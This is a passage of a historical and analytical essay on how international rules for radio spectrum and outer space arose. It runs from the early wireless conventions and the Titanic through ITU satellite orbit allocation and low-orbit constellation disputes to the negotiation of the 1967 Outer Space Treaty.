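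Meanwhile the American airwaves had no rules. In 1906 interference around Boston was so bad that the navy sent a torpedo boat to deliver messages to President Theodore Roosevelt aboard his yacht. Some amateurs jammed official traffic on purpose, commercial operators jammed each other, and obscene abuse filled much of the airtime. Admiral Evans, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, wanted the navy to control every coast station. The navy's Bureau of Equipment preferred to wait, because it expected one company to win all the business and thought it could then reach an agreement with that company.

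Exclusion from the next conference finally moved the Senate to approve the Berlin convention. The convention's members had planned the conference for London in June 1912, but in late 1911 they withdrew the invitation to the United States because it had not ratified. A navy officer, David Todd, had already complained that foreign stations accepted messages from American ships only as a courtesy. The Senate committee took up the treaty again on 21 February 1912 and finished its hearings in a few hours. The Senate approved the treaty in April, after every other signatory had ratified, and the invitation was restored. According to Howeth, the trade journal *Electrical World* had once welcomed the shelving of the treaty but later called the country an outcast from a wireless standpoint.

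Countries outside the union also benefit from less radio interference, but they cannot vote on the next set of rules or count on foreign stations to forward their messages. The Berlin convention combined all three benefits, which may be why a reluctant country eventually accepted the terms of joining.

### The *Titanic* and the law

The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. The *Californian* had stopped for the night within about 20 miles, but its only radio operator had shut down his set after 16 hours on duty. The *Carpathia*, which rescued 712 survivors, heard the distress call because its operator happened to have stayed up past the end of his watch to pick up some news. Over the next day, chatter from other operators repeatedly interrupted the *Carpathia*'s contact with the shore.

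Congress was already working on radio law before the *Titanic* sank, though people often credit the disaster with creating it. The Senate had reopened its consideration of the Berlin convention nearly eight weeks earlier, and Howeth points out that the bill to license stations had also left its committee before the sinking. Congress had required radio on larger ocean-going passenger ships in 1910, a year after radio calls helped save some 1,650 people from two ships that collided off Nantucket. That law required only one operator per ship. The weakness of this rule became obvious in November 1911, when the steamer *Prinz Joachim* hit a reef in the Bahamas before dawn. Six shore stations answered its call but no ships did, because most ships' operators were asleep. William Jennings Bryan, three times a candidate for president, was a passenger, and he then pressed Congress for a stricter law.

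The sinking of the *Titanic* ensured that these measures passed quickly. An act of 23 July 1912 required two operators and a backup power supply that could run the radio for at least four hours. The Radio Act of 13 August 1912 required federal licences for all commercial and amateur stations and their operators. It restricted amateurs to frequencies above 1,500 kilohertz, which engineers then considered nearly useless, and gave distress calls priority everywhere.

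The London conference met from 4 June to 5 July, between the disaster and these acts. It required some ships to keep a continuous radio watch and others to listen at set times, and it put operators under the captain's authority. It also moved ships' duty to answer each other into the main convention. By then Britain had much less to defend, since the Post Office had bought Marconi's British coast stations in 1909. Howeth counts 29 nations at the conference, and eight dominions and colonies with their own votes. The ITU counts 45 participants, probably because it treats the colonies differently.

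The delegates did not require ships to carry radio because they believed they had no power to do so. Instead, they passed a resolution asking governments to impose the requirement themselves and to agree on a common basis for their laws. The conference could regulate a station once it existed, but whether a ship had to carry one was a matter for maritime law. Governments took up that question in a separate treaty on safety at sea in 1914.

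### The American licensing system collapses

Broadcasting arrived after the First World War, and the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress had written for ships, was poorly suited to it. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue licences but gave him little power to refuse them. Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary in 1921, nevertheless assigned broadcasters frequencies and hours, mostly with their cooperation.

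In 1926 the government prosecuted the Zenith Radio Corporation, whose Chicago station had moved without permission to a frequency that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada. A federal court ruled in April that the Act gave Hoover no power to stop the move, and in July the Justice Department agreed. Hoover still had to license anyone who qualified, but could no longer tell them which frequency to use or when to broadcast. The Supreme Court later said that almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months, using whatever frequencies they liked. Established stations also changed frequency or raised their power, and in many places listeners heard several stations at once.

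This was a failure of national licensing that no international body could have repaired. The understanding with Canada was sound enough, but the US government could not make its own stations respect it. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 23 February 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse licences and decide each station's frequency, power and hours. The commission was to grant licences where this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences lasted for a limited time and gave their holders no ownership of a frequency.

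### Washington, 1927

Eight months later, the United States hosted the next international conference, which the war had delayed for a decade. Hoover presided, and the conference ran from 4 October to 25 November 1927. According to *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington* (1928), 78 governments signed the convention and its general regulations. Terrelle (1928), in *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington, 1927*, gives 79 countries, including colonies that signed separately. Nearly 300 government delegates attended, along with about 75 representatives of companies and other organisations.

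The main achievement of the 1927 Washington conference was a table that divided the usable spectrum into bands and gave each band to one or more types of service, a step engineers call allocation. A report from Washington in Papers Past's *Wave Lengths* describes how waves from 30,000 metres down were divided among fixed stations, broadcasters, amateurs, ships and aircraft. This would have been impractical in 1912, when the American delegates in London wanted rules for sharper tuning so that more stations could work in the same area. Other countries refused because they lacked transmitters that could keep to a narrow band. By 1927 vacuum-tube transmitters could do so. Governments had also discovered that short waves, which they had left largely to amateurs, could cross oceans at low power, so a badly placed station might now disturb listeners on another continent.

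The old difference between public and private operators came up again. European ministries that ran their own radio services wanted the treaty to cover charges, accounts and the handling of messages, as the telegraph rules did. The American government would not bind its private companies on such matters, so the delegates split the rules in two. Everyone signed the general regulations, which contained the table of bands and the technical rules. The commercial rules went into supplementary regulations, which 75 governments signed and the United States did not. The treaty lost little of its substance through the American refusal. In the British edition, *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1928), the general regulations and their appendices take up 117 pages and the supplementary regulations 14.

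The 1906 Berlin conference had dealt with Britain in much the same way. Both times, a country whose cooperation mattered could not accept one part of the rules because of its arrangements with private firms, and the others moved that part into a separate document. This left members with different obligations, but it was probably better than leaving out the country with the largest merchant fleet or the one with the most broadcasters.

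### Madrid, 1932

By 1932, one treaty covered telegraphs and telephones and another covered radio. The same bureau in Bern served both, and in most European countries the same ministry applied both. The telegraph and radio conferences met side by side in Madrid that year and merged the two treaties. The resulting International Telecommunication Convention, signed on 9 December 1932, created the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The name came into use at the start of 1934, although the ITU traces its history to 1865.

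The merger could easily have driven away the United States, which belonged to the radio treaty but had stayed out of the telegraph treaty for over sixty years. The delegates therefore kept the common convention short and put the detailed rules in separate sets for telegraphs, telephones and radio. A government could join the union by accepting any one set. *ITU Convention 1932* (1934), the American proclamation of the treaty, lists the convention, the general radio regulations and a final radio protocol, but none of the telegraph or telephone rules. Eight days before the proclamation, Congress had made a similar merger at home by replacing the Federal Radio Commission with a Federal Communications Commission that also covered telephones and telegraphs.

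### Common bands, national licences

Under the Washington rules, which Madrid largely kept, governments decided together what each band was for. Each government chose frequencies within those bands for its own stations, provided they did not interfere with another country's services. It also inspected its stations and punished those that broke the rules. Governments sent the details of their stations to the bureau in Bern, which published them but had no power to approve or reject them.

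The arrangement suited countries with very different domestic systems. A European ministry could run every station while the United States licensed hundreds of private broadcasters, and both could use the same frequency table. National licensing also gave the treaty its limited enforcement, since a station that ignored the table could lose its licence. This worked only where the national regulator had real powers, as the Americans had learned in 1926, and was willing to use them to protect listeners abroad.

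The table assigned bands to services but set no limit on how much of a band any one country could take. This seemed a minor omission in 1927 because few countries had many stations and most of the short-wave spectrum was still unused.

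## Who decides which country gets which frequencies and orbits?

By the end of the Second World War, governments wanted far more short-wave stations than the bands could hold. The bureau in Bern had published every station they reported, including some that interfered with one another and some that nobody had built. The ITU's members met in Atlantic City in 1947 to fix this. Roberts recounts in *A Lost Connection* that they made the ITU a specialised agency of the United Nations and gave it a permanent secretariat and a council to act between conferences. They also created an International Frequency Registration Board, which examined each new station for likely interference before recording it.

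The reformers had also hoped to replan the crowded bands from scratch. From 1948 to 1950, a provisional board tried to fit every country's short-wave stations into one list, but it gave up because countries had requested far too much. Governments mostly kept the frequencies they were already using, and newcomers had to look for unused ones.

Since 1994 a full-time Radiocommunication Bureau has examined the filings, and the part-time Radio Regulations Board hears disputes such as the Adriatic one. Governments make the rules at world conferences, now held about every four years, by revising a binding treaty called the Radio Regulations. Each member has one vote, but delegates usually negotiate until nobody objects. A country that cannot accept a rule can often get an exemption in a footnote. Article 4.4 also lets any government depart from the frequency table if its station causes no harmful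 interference to stations that follow the rules and claims no protection from them.

After a conference allocates a band to a service, it may also allot channels in that band, and orbital positions for satellites, to particular countries. Each government then assigns channels to its own stations. Governments skip allotment in most bands, and for fifty years the main dispute over satellites has been whether they should.

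### From a national regulator to the register

Suppose a Kenyan company wants a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, about 22,300 miles above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in exactly a day, so it appears to stand still and a fixed dish can always point at it. The filing for this satellite goes through five stages.

1. The company asks Kenya's regulator to file for it, because the ITU accepts filings only from governments.
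2. The regulator sends the Bureau the satellite's position, frequencies, power and coverage. The date of receipt fixes its place in the queue.
3. The Bureau checks that the frequency table permits the service and publishes the filing, so that other governments can see whether it threatens their satellites.
4. Kenya seeks agreement from governments with earlier filings that might suffer interference. The operators' engineers do most of the negotiating, and the newcomer makes most of the adjustments, such as lowering its power or narrowing its beam.
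5. Within seven years, the company must have a satellite at the position, able to transmit, and keep it there for 90 days. Kenya notifies the Bureau, which enters the details in the Master International Frequency Register.

Governments that file later must then protect the Kenyan satellite from harmful interference. Registration does not give Kenya ownership of the position or protection against satellites with earlier rights. The company also needs a licence from Tanzania to sell its service there. If a government with an earlier filing withholds its agreement, Kenya may still be able to register, but it must stop any harmful interference its satellite causes to that government's satellite.

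The rights are meant to be temporary, but Roberts describes how operators prolong them by declaring very long lifetimes, replacing old satellites and filing again for later periods, so a large network can hold a position almost indefinitely.

If an operator ignores the register, the ITU cannot fine it or switch off its transmitter. Arbitration is compulsory only between governments that have both accepted an optional protocol. In 2010 the Board urged Iran to stop jamming Persian-language channels on European satellites, but the jamming continued. Since 2023 Iran has itself complained about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which works there through smuggled terminals that Iran has not licensed. The Board found that this broke the rules and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for the satellites, to have the terminals disabled, but Iranians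 went on using them.

Even so, Roberts found that relatively few satellites operated without regard to registration. If an operator doesn't register its frequencies, later operators have no duty to avoid them, which is a serious risk for something as expensive as a satellite. National regulators also use their own powers to support the ITU. American rules required some low-orbit services to obtain a favourable finding from the ITU's Bureau before starting, according to *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), an order from the FCC, the American communications regulator.

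### First come, first served, or a share for everyone

The geostationary orbit is in effect a single line around the Earth. Roberts estimates that 1,800 satellites could fit on it without a risk of collision, but interference sets a much lower limit. At the two-degree spacing that the FCC uses for American satellites, the orbit has 180 positions for satellites that share a band and serve the same wide area. Many of these positions are over oceans, with few customers in view.

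In the 1970s most developing countries had no satellites and feared that the best orbital positions would be gone before they could afford any. Latecomers also face higher costs, since they have to design around existing satellites. These countries wanted a conference to divide positions and channels among countries in advance, with each share reserved until its owner was ready to use it. The United States and other countries with satellites objected that reserved positions would lie empty and that a plan would lock in the technology of the year it was written.

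The first-come, first-served rule also wastes positions, because it rewards governments for filing before they need anything. Filing was cheap, so operators asked for more than they could use, and those with genuine projects then had to negotiate around "paper satellites" that would never be launched. Poor countries could also file for more than they needed. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed for sixteen positions suitable for linking Asia with the United States, hoping to sell the rights to satellite operators. Other governments pressed it to cut the number to six, which was still far more than it needed.

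According to Cowhey (1990), in *The international telecommunications regime*, the industrial countries made a first concession in 1973 by accepting a new treaty article that acknowledged a duty to discuss burdens on developing countries, while trying to show that engineers could fit more users into the spectrum. In 1977 a conference planned the entire television satellite service for countries outside the Americas, assigning them orbital positions and channels. Most countries in Europe and Africa got five channels each. Hardly anyone had yet launched such a satellite, so the plan took little from existing users.

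In the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, several equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and Zaire, claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it, and that no treaty had defined where outer space begins. Under the declaration, anyone wanting to place a satellite there would need their permission.

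The claim failed. Other governments replied that the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim any part of space, and satellite operators never asked the signatories for permission. The legal argument was also weak, since every orbit depends on the Earth's gravity, and the signatories had no means of removing a satellite. They did gain some wording in 1982, when the ITU's members added a reference to developing countries' needs and "the geographical situation of particular countries" to the article on equitable access, but it doesn't give any country an orbital position.

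### What the planners won

The 1979 conference revised the whole frequency table for the first time in twenty years, and by then developing countries had most of the votes. They won a resolution stating that registration should give no permanent priority, and another calling for a conference to guarantee every country equitable access to the orbit in practice.

Governments chose which bands to plan at that conference's first session in 1985, and wrote the plan at its second in 1988. Every country received at least one geostationary position, with enough spectrum for a satellite covering its own territory. Each position could shift within a set arc to make room for others, and countries could use capacity reserved for another country until that country needed it.

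Developing countries gained guaranteed access that no longer depended on how early they filed. The countries with satellites accepted the principle of planning but gave up little, because the plan covered bands that were nearly empty, while the bands full of working satellites stayed under first come, first served. A position that covers only one small country is also hard to run profitably, since a satellite costs much the same however few people it serves. A country that could not afford to launch a satellite gained little from the guarantee unless it could find partners.

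### Did power settle it?

Krasner argues that global communications mostly pose problems like the choice between standards P and Q, where both sides want to agree but prefer different outcomes. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such arrangements. Other theorists asked how better information or monitoring could help governments reach the frontier. In Krasner's view, governments were disputing which point on the frontier to choose, and bargaining power decided which one they got.

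In the four cases he compares, rules emerged where strong states could not get what they wanted alone, and those rules changed when new technology shifted power. Where strong states could act alone and governments disagreed on basic principles, those states did as they pleased.

| Matter | Dispute | Could strong states act alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | Who gets which bands and positions | No, because others' transmitters could spoil their signals | Rules |
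| Telecommunications | Who may carry international calls, and on what terms | No, because a call needs consent at both ends | Rules |
| Broadcasting across borders | Whether a country may refuse foreign programmes | Largely | None |
| Remote sensing | Whether a country must consent to being observed from space | Yes | None |

The United States began Landsat, its civilian remote sensing programme, in 1972 without asking the countries it photographed, which could not stop it. Under the remote sensing principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986, countries should share the data on reasonable terms but do not need consent from the countries they photograph.

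In broadcasting, Krasner's finding holds for the right to send programmes abroad but not for the signals that carry them. Western governments transmitted to the Soviet bloc without permission, though the Soviet Union jammed them. But governments agreed on more than the table shows. The Radio Regulations require satellite broadcasters to keep their signals off other countries' territory as far as practicable, unless those countries agree.

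Cowhey offers a rival explanation for telecommunications. Pairs of national telephone monopolies set prices for international calls and split the revenue roughly equally, and the ITU's rules discouraged anyone from undercutting them. One company made $700,000 profit leasing a circuit that cost $53,000 to provide. Officials sincerely believed that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and they benefited politically at home from saying so. The arrangement came under attack after reformers defeated the domestic monopolies in a few important countries. Power helps explain why those countries could then press others to change, but not why they stopped wanting the old rules themselves.

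The satellite plan of 1988 is the hardest test of Krasner's explanation based on power, because countries with no satellites won concessions from countries with many. Krasner can answer that power over spectrum was more evenly spread, since the satellite powers needed everyone else to respect their frequencies. But developing countries also had enough votes to call the conference, because each ITU member has one vote. If a voting rule counts as a source of power, then the institution itself affects the outcome and doesn't just reflect which countries were already strong.

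Theories of international regimes usually fall into three schools, which stress power, shared interests, or knowledge and ideas. In *The International Radio Spectrum Management*, El-Moghazi and Whalley (2019) tested these theories on radio spectrum and found that none could explain its management alone. They tentatively favour combining them. The 2012 world conference also counts against a simple explanation based on power, because African and Arab governments won a mobile-phone allocation in the 700 MHz band that was not on the agenda and that European governments had wanted to put off.

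### Constellations in low orbit

A satellite a few hundred miles up crosses the sky in minutes, so a broadband service needs hundreds or thousands of satellites to always have one in view. Reserving positions for countries makes little sense for these satellites, because they pass over nearly everyone. They also use the same frequencies wherever they go, which makes an early filing even more valuable.

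At first, an operator could secure rights for an entire constellation by launching a single satellite. The 2019 conference set deadlines for the main broadband bands. After the usual seven years, an operator has two more years to launch 10 per cent of its satellites, five to launch half, and seven to launch them all. If it falls behind, the ITU shrinks its registered constellation. An operator that has launched 60 of 1,000 satellites at the first deadline keeps rights for 600, ten times what it has in orbit. The ITU can apply this sanction because it controls the register.

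One government filed for 200,000 satellites at the end of 2025. The deadlines would require it to have 20,000 in orbit by the end of 2034 and 100,000 by the end of 2037. For comparison, the trade publication SatNews reported in October 2026 that the FCC had approved a SpaceX constellation of 15,000. Competitors have to plan around the 200,000-satellite filing for nine years before it can first be reduced.

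The fiercest argument is about power limits. When a low-orbit satellite passes between a dish and the geostationary satellite the dish points at, its signal can drown out the geostationary satellite's. The 2000 conference therefore capped the combined power that a constellation of low-orbit satellites may deliver to such a dish, a cap known as the equivalent power flux-density limit.

Engineers based the limits on constellations proposed in the 1990s, and the FCC considers them far too strict. It cites an American study which found that geostationary satellites would have to be at least 25 degrees apart in one major band and 46 in another to give one another the protection the limits require. The ITU presumes that interference between them is negligible beyond 6 and 8 degrees. Viasat, which operates geostationary satellites, objects that interference from a moving satellite comes and goes,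 while interference from a fixed neighbour is constant. The FCC accepts that difference but still thinks the gap between the study's figures and the ITU's is too large to ignore.

In 2023 the United States and nine other countries in the Americas asked that year's world conference to put a review of the limits on the 2027 agenda. The conference refused, but allowed technical studies "without any regulatory consequences". The studies have gone slowly. At a meeting in May 2025 the working group received nine papers, had time for little more than introducing them, and could not agree on a title for its document.

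The FCC then acted alone, giving SpaceX and Amazon waivers in early 2026 and replacing the limits within the United States on 30 April. Operators of low-orbit and geostationary satellites must now negotiate in good faith. If they fail to agree, a low-orbit constellation may reduce the average throughput of a modern geostationary link by at most 3 per cent and add at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of time the link is unavailable. It must also keep its transmissions at least three degrees away from the geostationary arc. The FCC expects capacity to rise by 100 to 700 per cent, though these figures come from SpaceX and Amazon, which both wanted the change.

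The FCC did not cap the combined effect of several constellations. If five constellations each took 3 per cent of a link's throughput, the link could lose about 15 per cent. Alta Grove reports that Viasat wants the 2027 conference to settle limits on this combined effect, and warns that companies will otherwise hesitate to invest.

The treaty lets a government accept higher power on its own territory, so the American move does not break it. Other governments can do the same without waiting for a conference, and some have acted before a conference in the past. El-Moghazi and Whalley (2021), in *The International Spectrum Management Regime*, report criticism that the ITU's radio sector is losing relevance, partly because several countries planned their 5G frequencies before the 2019 conference had decided on them. The FCC's order also changes the bargaining over a common rule. The United States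 now has the limits it wants at home, so a stalemate hurts it less, and in Fearon's model a government in that position is better able to hold out.

### Shanghai, 2027

American companies still need other countries, because a global constellation earns much of its money abroad. *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in November the US government settled its positions for the next world conference, where it plans to promote the FCC's sharing rules. The conference will be in Shanghai. Together with the assembly that precedes it, it will run from 11 October to 12 November 2027 (ITU, 2025).

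China's role as host worries some Americans. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026) expect China to push for rules against American interests. In Via Satellite's *China's Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026), an Amazon executive says that hosts generally have an advantage, and another company's head of regulation says that fear of hacking has already kept Americans away from preparatory meetings. These are interested parties, and none of them points to a rule that China has obtained by hosting. In *Winning the Space Race Will Require a Diplomatic Victory at WRC-27*, Pearl (2026) argues that the United States needs effective diplomacy before and during the conference to keep its lead in satellites, which implies that technical and economic strength alone do not decide the outcome.

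Satellites dominate the agenda of the Shanghai conference. Governments will consider new frequencies for satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, and ways to stop unauthorised terminals like those in Iran. They discussed draft texts on both subjects in Geneva in October 2026, along with possible changes to Article 4.4, according to Yicai's *中国代表团完成国际电信联盟无线电通信部门第四研究组会议参会任务* (2026), a Chinese news report. They also discussed the power limits there, but the ITU's official agenda includes these only for one band near 17 GHz, and only outside the Americas. Unless delegates go beyond their agenda, as they did in 2012, supporters of a general revision can win at most a place on the agenda of the following conference, around 2031.

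## Why did outer space get a treaty and a committee but no agency?

Governments were already discussing space as a matter of disarmament when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. That August, Britain and other Western powers had proposed controls on weapons in space, and talks in the autumn led to a call for experts to design an inspection system, according to *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law for solar power satellites. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, so neither superpower would discuss satellites and missiles separately. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to ban military uses of space if the United States gave up its bases abroad, which the United States would not do.

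The same Soviet offer included a UN agency to coordinate space research. Some lawyers wanted a much stronger body. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, the American lawyer and amateur rocket engineer Andrew Haley proposed a world authority whose licence any country would need to launch or even own a spacecraft.

Other lawyers preferred to wait. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that no government had objected when Sputnik passed over its territory. The longer governments went without objecting, the stronger the custom became that satellites could fly over any country. The United States was planning spy satellites, so it had good reason to let that custom grow.

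The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air traffic, might also have taken on the work. In 1956 its legal commission tentatively suggested that the organization could regulate space. American officials feared that regulation by a civil aviation agency would endanger their spy satellites, and they persuaded the organization's president to keep space off the agenda. Governments usually try an existing body before creating a new one, but here the United States blocked that option.

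A small UN committee suited the United States better because it would have no powers of its own and would exclude communist China, which did not then hold China's seat at the UN. The Americans had also just attended a conference on the law of the sea with some ninety delegations, which nobody could control. President Eisenhower asked the General Assembly for a committee in September 1958. Galloway (1997), in *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, recalls that Eisenhower sent a plane to Texas for Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, so that Johnson could tell the Assembly that both parties supported the idea.

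### Getting Moscow to attend

In December 1958 the UN General Assembly created a temporary Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) with 18 members. The committee was to consider what the UN was already doing in space, how governments might organise their cooperation, and what legal problems might arise, according to *COPUOS History*, an outline by the UN's space office (UNOOSA).

Only three of the committee's 18 members, the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia, belonged to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union called the committee "one-sided and heavily weighted in favor of the Western powers", and all three refused to attend. India and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) also stayed away, because they thought the committee could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union, the only country that had launched a satellite before 1958. The remaining 13 members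 reported in 1959 that governments did not need a new space agency for the time being. The United States did not want one by then, and the Soviet Union was not there to argue for one.

The Assembly made the committee permanent in December 1959 and added Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Austria and Lebanon. In 1961 it added Chad, Mongolia, Morocco and Sierra Leone. These changes raised the Soviet bloc from 3 of 18 seats to 7 of 24 and then 8 of 28, still less than a third. Moscow would have lost every contested vote under majority voting, so more seats alone could not have been enough.

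The consensus rule solved this problem because no majority could outvote a member that objected. Galloway, who advised Congress on space and attended many of the sessions, dates the agreement on consensus to 1959. But the superpowers kept arguing over procedure, and the chairman announced the rule only in March 1962, when the committee began work with the Soviet bloc present. The rule also protected the United States, because the UN was admitting new members every year and Washington could no longer count on a majority there.

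### The bargains of 1962 and 1963

The superpowers disagreed from the start about who could operate in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that would have reserved space for states. That year Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which set up a private company, Comsat, to run commercial satellites. The United States could not accept a rule that would have outlawed Comsat. The compromise allowed private operators in space but made each state responsible to other states for what its operators did there.

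Spy satellites divided the United States and the Soviet Union just as sharply. The Soviet draft declaration would have condemned gathering intelligence from orbit, and the Americans refused to discuss it. But the Soviet Union had begun flying its own spy satellites in 1962, and in 1963 it dropped the demand. The resulting declaration did not mention spy satellites, so both countries kept using them.

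Neither superpower wanted to keep its armed forces out of space altogether. India repeatedly demanded this, but the two powers conceded only a mention of peaceful purposes in the preamble. They were willing to give up nuclear weapons in orbit, and the test ban led to an agreement on this. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which are harder to detect from a distance and would have revived the old dispute over inspectors. In October the General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit.

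On 13 December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles, which collected most of these bargains. Under it, every state was free to explore space, and no state could claim any of it. States were responsible for their national activities in space, liable for damage, and bound to help astronauts in distress. The declaration was not a treaty, but the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, said it reflected international law as UN members accepted it and that his country intended to respect it.

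These bargains required very little of an international body. Eisenhower had suggested in 1960 that the UN verify every launch in advance, which would have meant inspectors at Soviet and American launch sites. The 1963 rules required no inspectors there, because each superpower would monitor the other with its own instruments. Other organizations were also taking on civilian work. The ITU dealt with satellite frequencies, the World Meteorological Organization took up weather satellites, and the jointly owned Intelsat soon provided international communications links. Galloway sees Intelsat's origins as the turn away from a world space agency and towards separate arrangements for separate uses.

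### Two drafts and a treaty

In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American lander followed within months. State Department officials worried that people might reach the Moon before any binding rule stopped their governments from claiming it. Johnson, now president, proposed a treaty on 7 May, and both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, who had succeeded Stevenson, later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent from the start, mainly because both had copied from the 1963 declaration and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

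The rest took until December.

| Matter | American position | Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Visits to bases on the Moon | Full access at all times | Only by reciprocal arrangement | Reciprocal, with reasonable advance notice |
| Tracking stations on Earth | Each host country decides whom to admit | A country that admits one state must admit all | Each host decides, after considering requests equally |
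| Reports to the UN | States report their activities | Nothing | States report as far as feasible |

The Americans gave way easily on the first point, since it did not affect their plans. Tracking stations were harder to agree on. The Soviet Union had few friends in places suited to them and feared that America's allies would shut it out. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, objected to a rule that would open their territory to anyone. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, warned that under such a rule the superpowers might be the only two countries to sign. The Soviets also realised that the rule might oblige them to accept American stations on their own soil. They dropped it, and in return the Americans accepted that visits on the Moon would be by appointment.

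The General Assembly unanimously approved the text of the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December 1966. Sixty countries signed it on 27 January 1967, and it came into force that October.

Article I opens space to every state and says that exploration "shall be carried out for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Article II forbids states to acquire any part of space by claiming, using or occupying it. This was later an obstacle for equatorial countries that claimed the geostationary orbit above them. Article II leaves open whether a company may own the ice or metal it digs up.

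Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from celestial bodies. It also bars states from building military bases, testing weapons or holding manoeuvres on the Moon. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that cross space on their way to a target.

American senators questioned what the treaty required the United States to share and how it would be enforced. Albert Gore asked whether Article I obliged the country to share its communications satellites. Goldberg said that it did not, and the Foreign Relations Committee stated for the record that the United States would decide how to share the benefits of its space programme. The committee also worried about Article IV, because the treaty allows visits to bases on the Moon but not inspection of objects in orbit. Rusk replied that the United States could monitor a weapons system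 in space. Cyrus Vance, another senior official, conceded that the Soviets could orbit a few bombs unnoticed but thought so few would hardly matter, since missiles on land and in submarines were more effective and cheaper. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April 1967.

Critics concluded that the superpowers had given up only what they did not want. *The Province of All Mankind* quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep space free of weapons. There is considerable truth in this criticism, and it also helps explain why the treaty has no agency. A collaboration problem needs inspectors when states can gain by cheating, and orbiting bombs offered little advantage. Where the military advantage was larger, as with spy satellites and anti-satellite weapons, the superpowers wrote no rule that an agency could have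 enforced.

Two days before the treaty's signing ceremony, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circuit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department considered this a clear violation. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced that it was not, because the missile did not complete an orbit. The administration thought the weapon inferior to ordinary missiles and did not want to damage the treaty over it. An international agency might have judged whether the missile violated the treaty, but none existed, so the United States settled the question by its own political judgment.

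### Each state licenses its own

Under the compromise over private operators, Article VI makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The treaty doesn't specify what a licence should require or which ministry should issue it, and no international office checks that states comply.

An American company therefore deals mainly with American regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches, the FCC licenses its use of radio frequencies, and an office of the Commerce Department licenses any cameras it uses to photograph the Earth from space. In 2017 the FCC refused a start-up called Swarm Technologies permission to operate four satellites, each about the size of a paperback, because other operators might be unable to track them. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. No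 international body could punish Swarm, but the company needed the FCC's approval for everything it planned to do next, and it paid a $900,000 penalty.

The Swarm case also shows the weakness of the arrangement, because the company launched its satellites on another country's rocket. Article VI requires the "appropriate" state to supervise but does not define the word, so an operator with offices in several countries can look for the most lenient state. Private radio stations did much the same when they broadcast to Switzerland from Italy.

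Unlike radio law, however, space law gives states a financial reason to regulate strictly. Under Article VII and a later convention, a state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the territory for it is liable for damage the object causes. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid Canada three million Canadian dollars, a sum the two governments negotiated themselves. A state that regulates leniently therefore risks having to pay for damage, which is probably why many countries require operators to buy insurance.

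### Who was in the room

Space lawyers have long described the making of this law as unusually inclusive, because the committee worked by consensus and the Assembly adopted the treaty unanimously. Galloway praises consensus for encouraging members to sympathise with differing views. But according to recent archival research, the major powers shut poorer states out at nearly every stage. The research draws on UN records and on diplomatic files from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and India.

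Western governments said they had chosen the committee's first members for their scientific capacity, sometimes citing participation in the International Geophysical Year, the worldwide research programme of 1957–58. But four-fifths of the UN's members had taken part. In 1961 Nigeria wanted a seat and at first had the support of both superpowers. The Soviet Union turned against it less than 36 hours before the vote, and officials changed "Nigeria" to "Sierra Leone" by hand on the printed resolutions. Ghana learned that it might get a seat a few hours before the vote and declined. The committee did not grow again until 1974.

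A seat on the committee was of limited use to a country with too few diplomats to fill it. Adam Malick Sow represented Chad on the committee and both its subcommittees while also serving as ambassador in Washington. In June 1962 he was Chad's only representative at a meeting of space scientists in Geneva, and he had to leave two weeks early to prepare for the General Assembly. Segregation made it hard for African embassies to bring in more staff, since landlords would rent only about one in twenty available homes in Washington to Black diplomats. Delegates often had to ask the State Department for help with housing and schools, so they depended on a government they might want to oppose.

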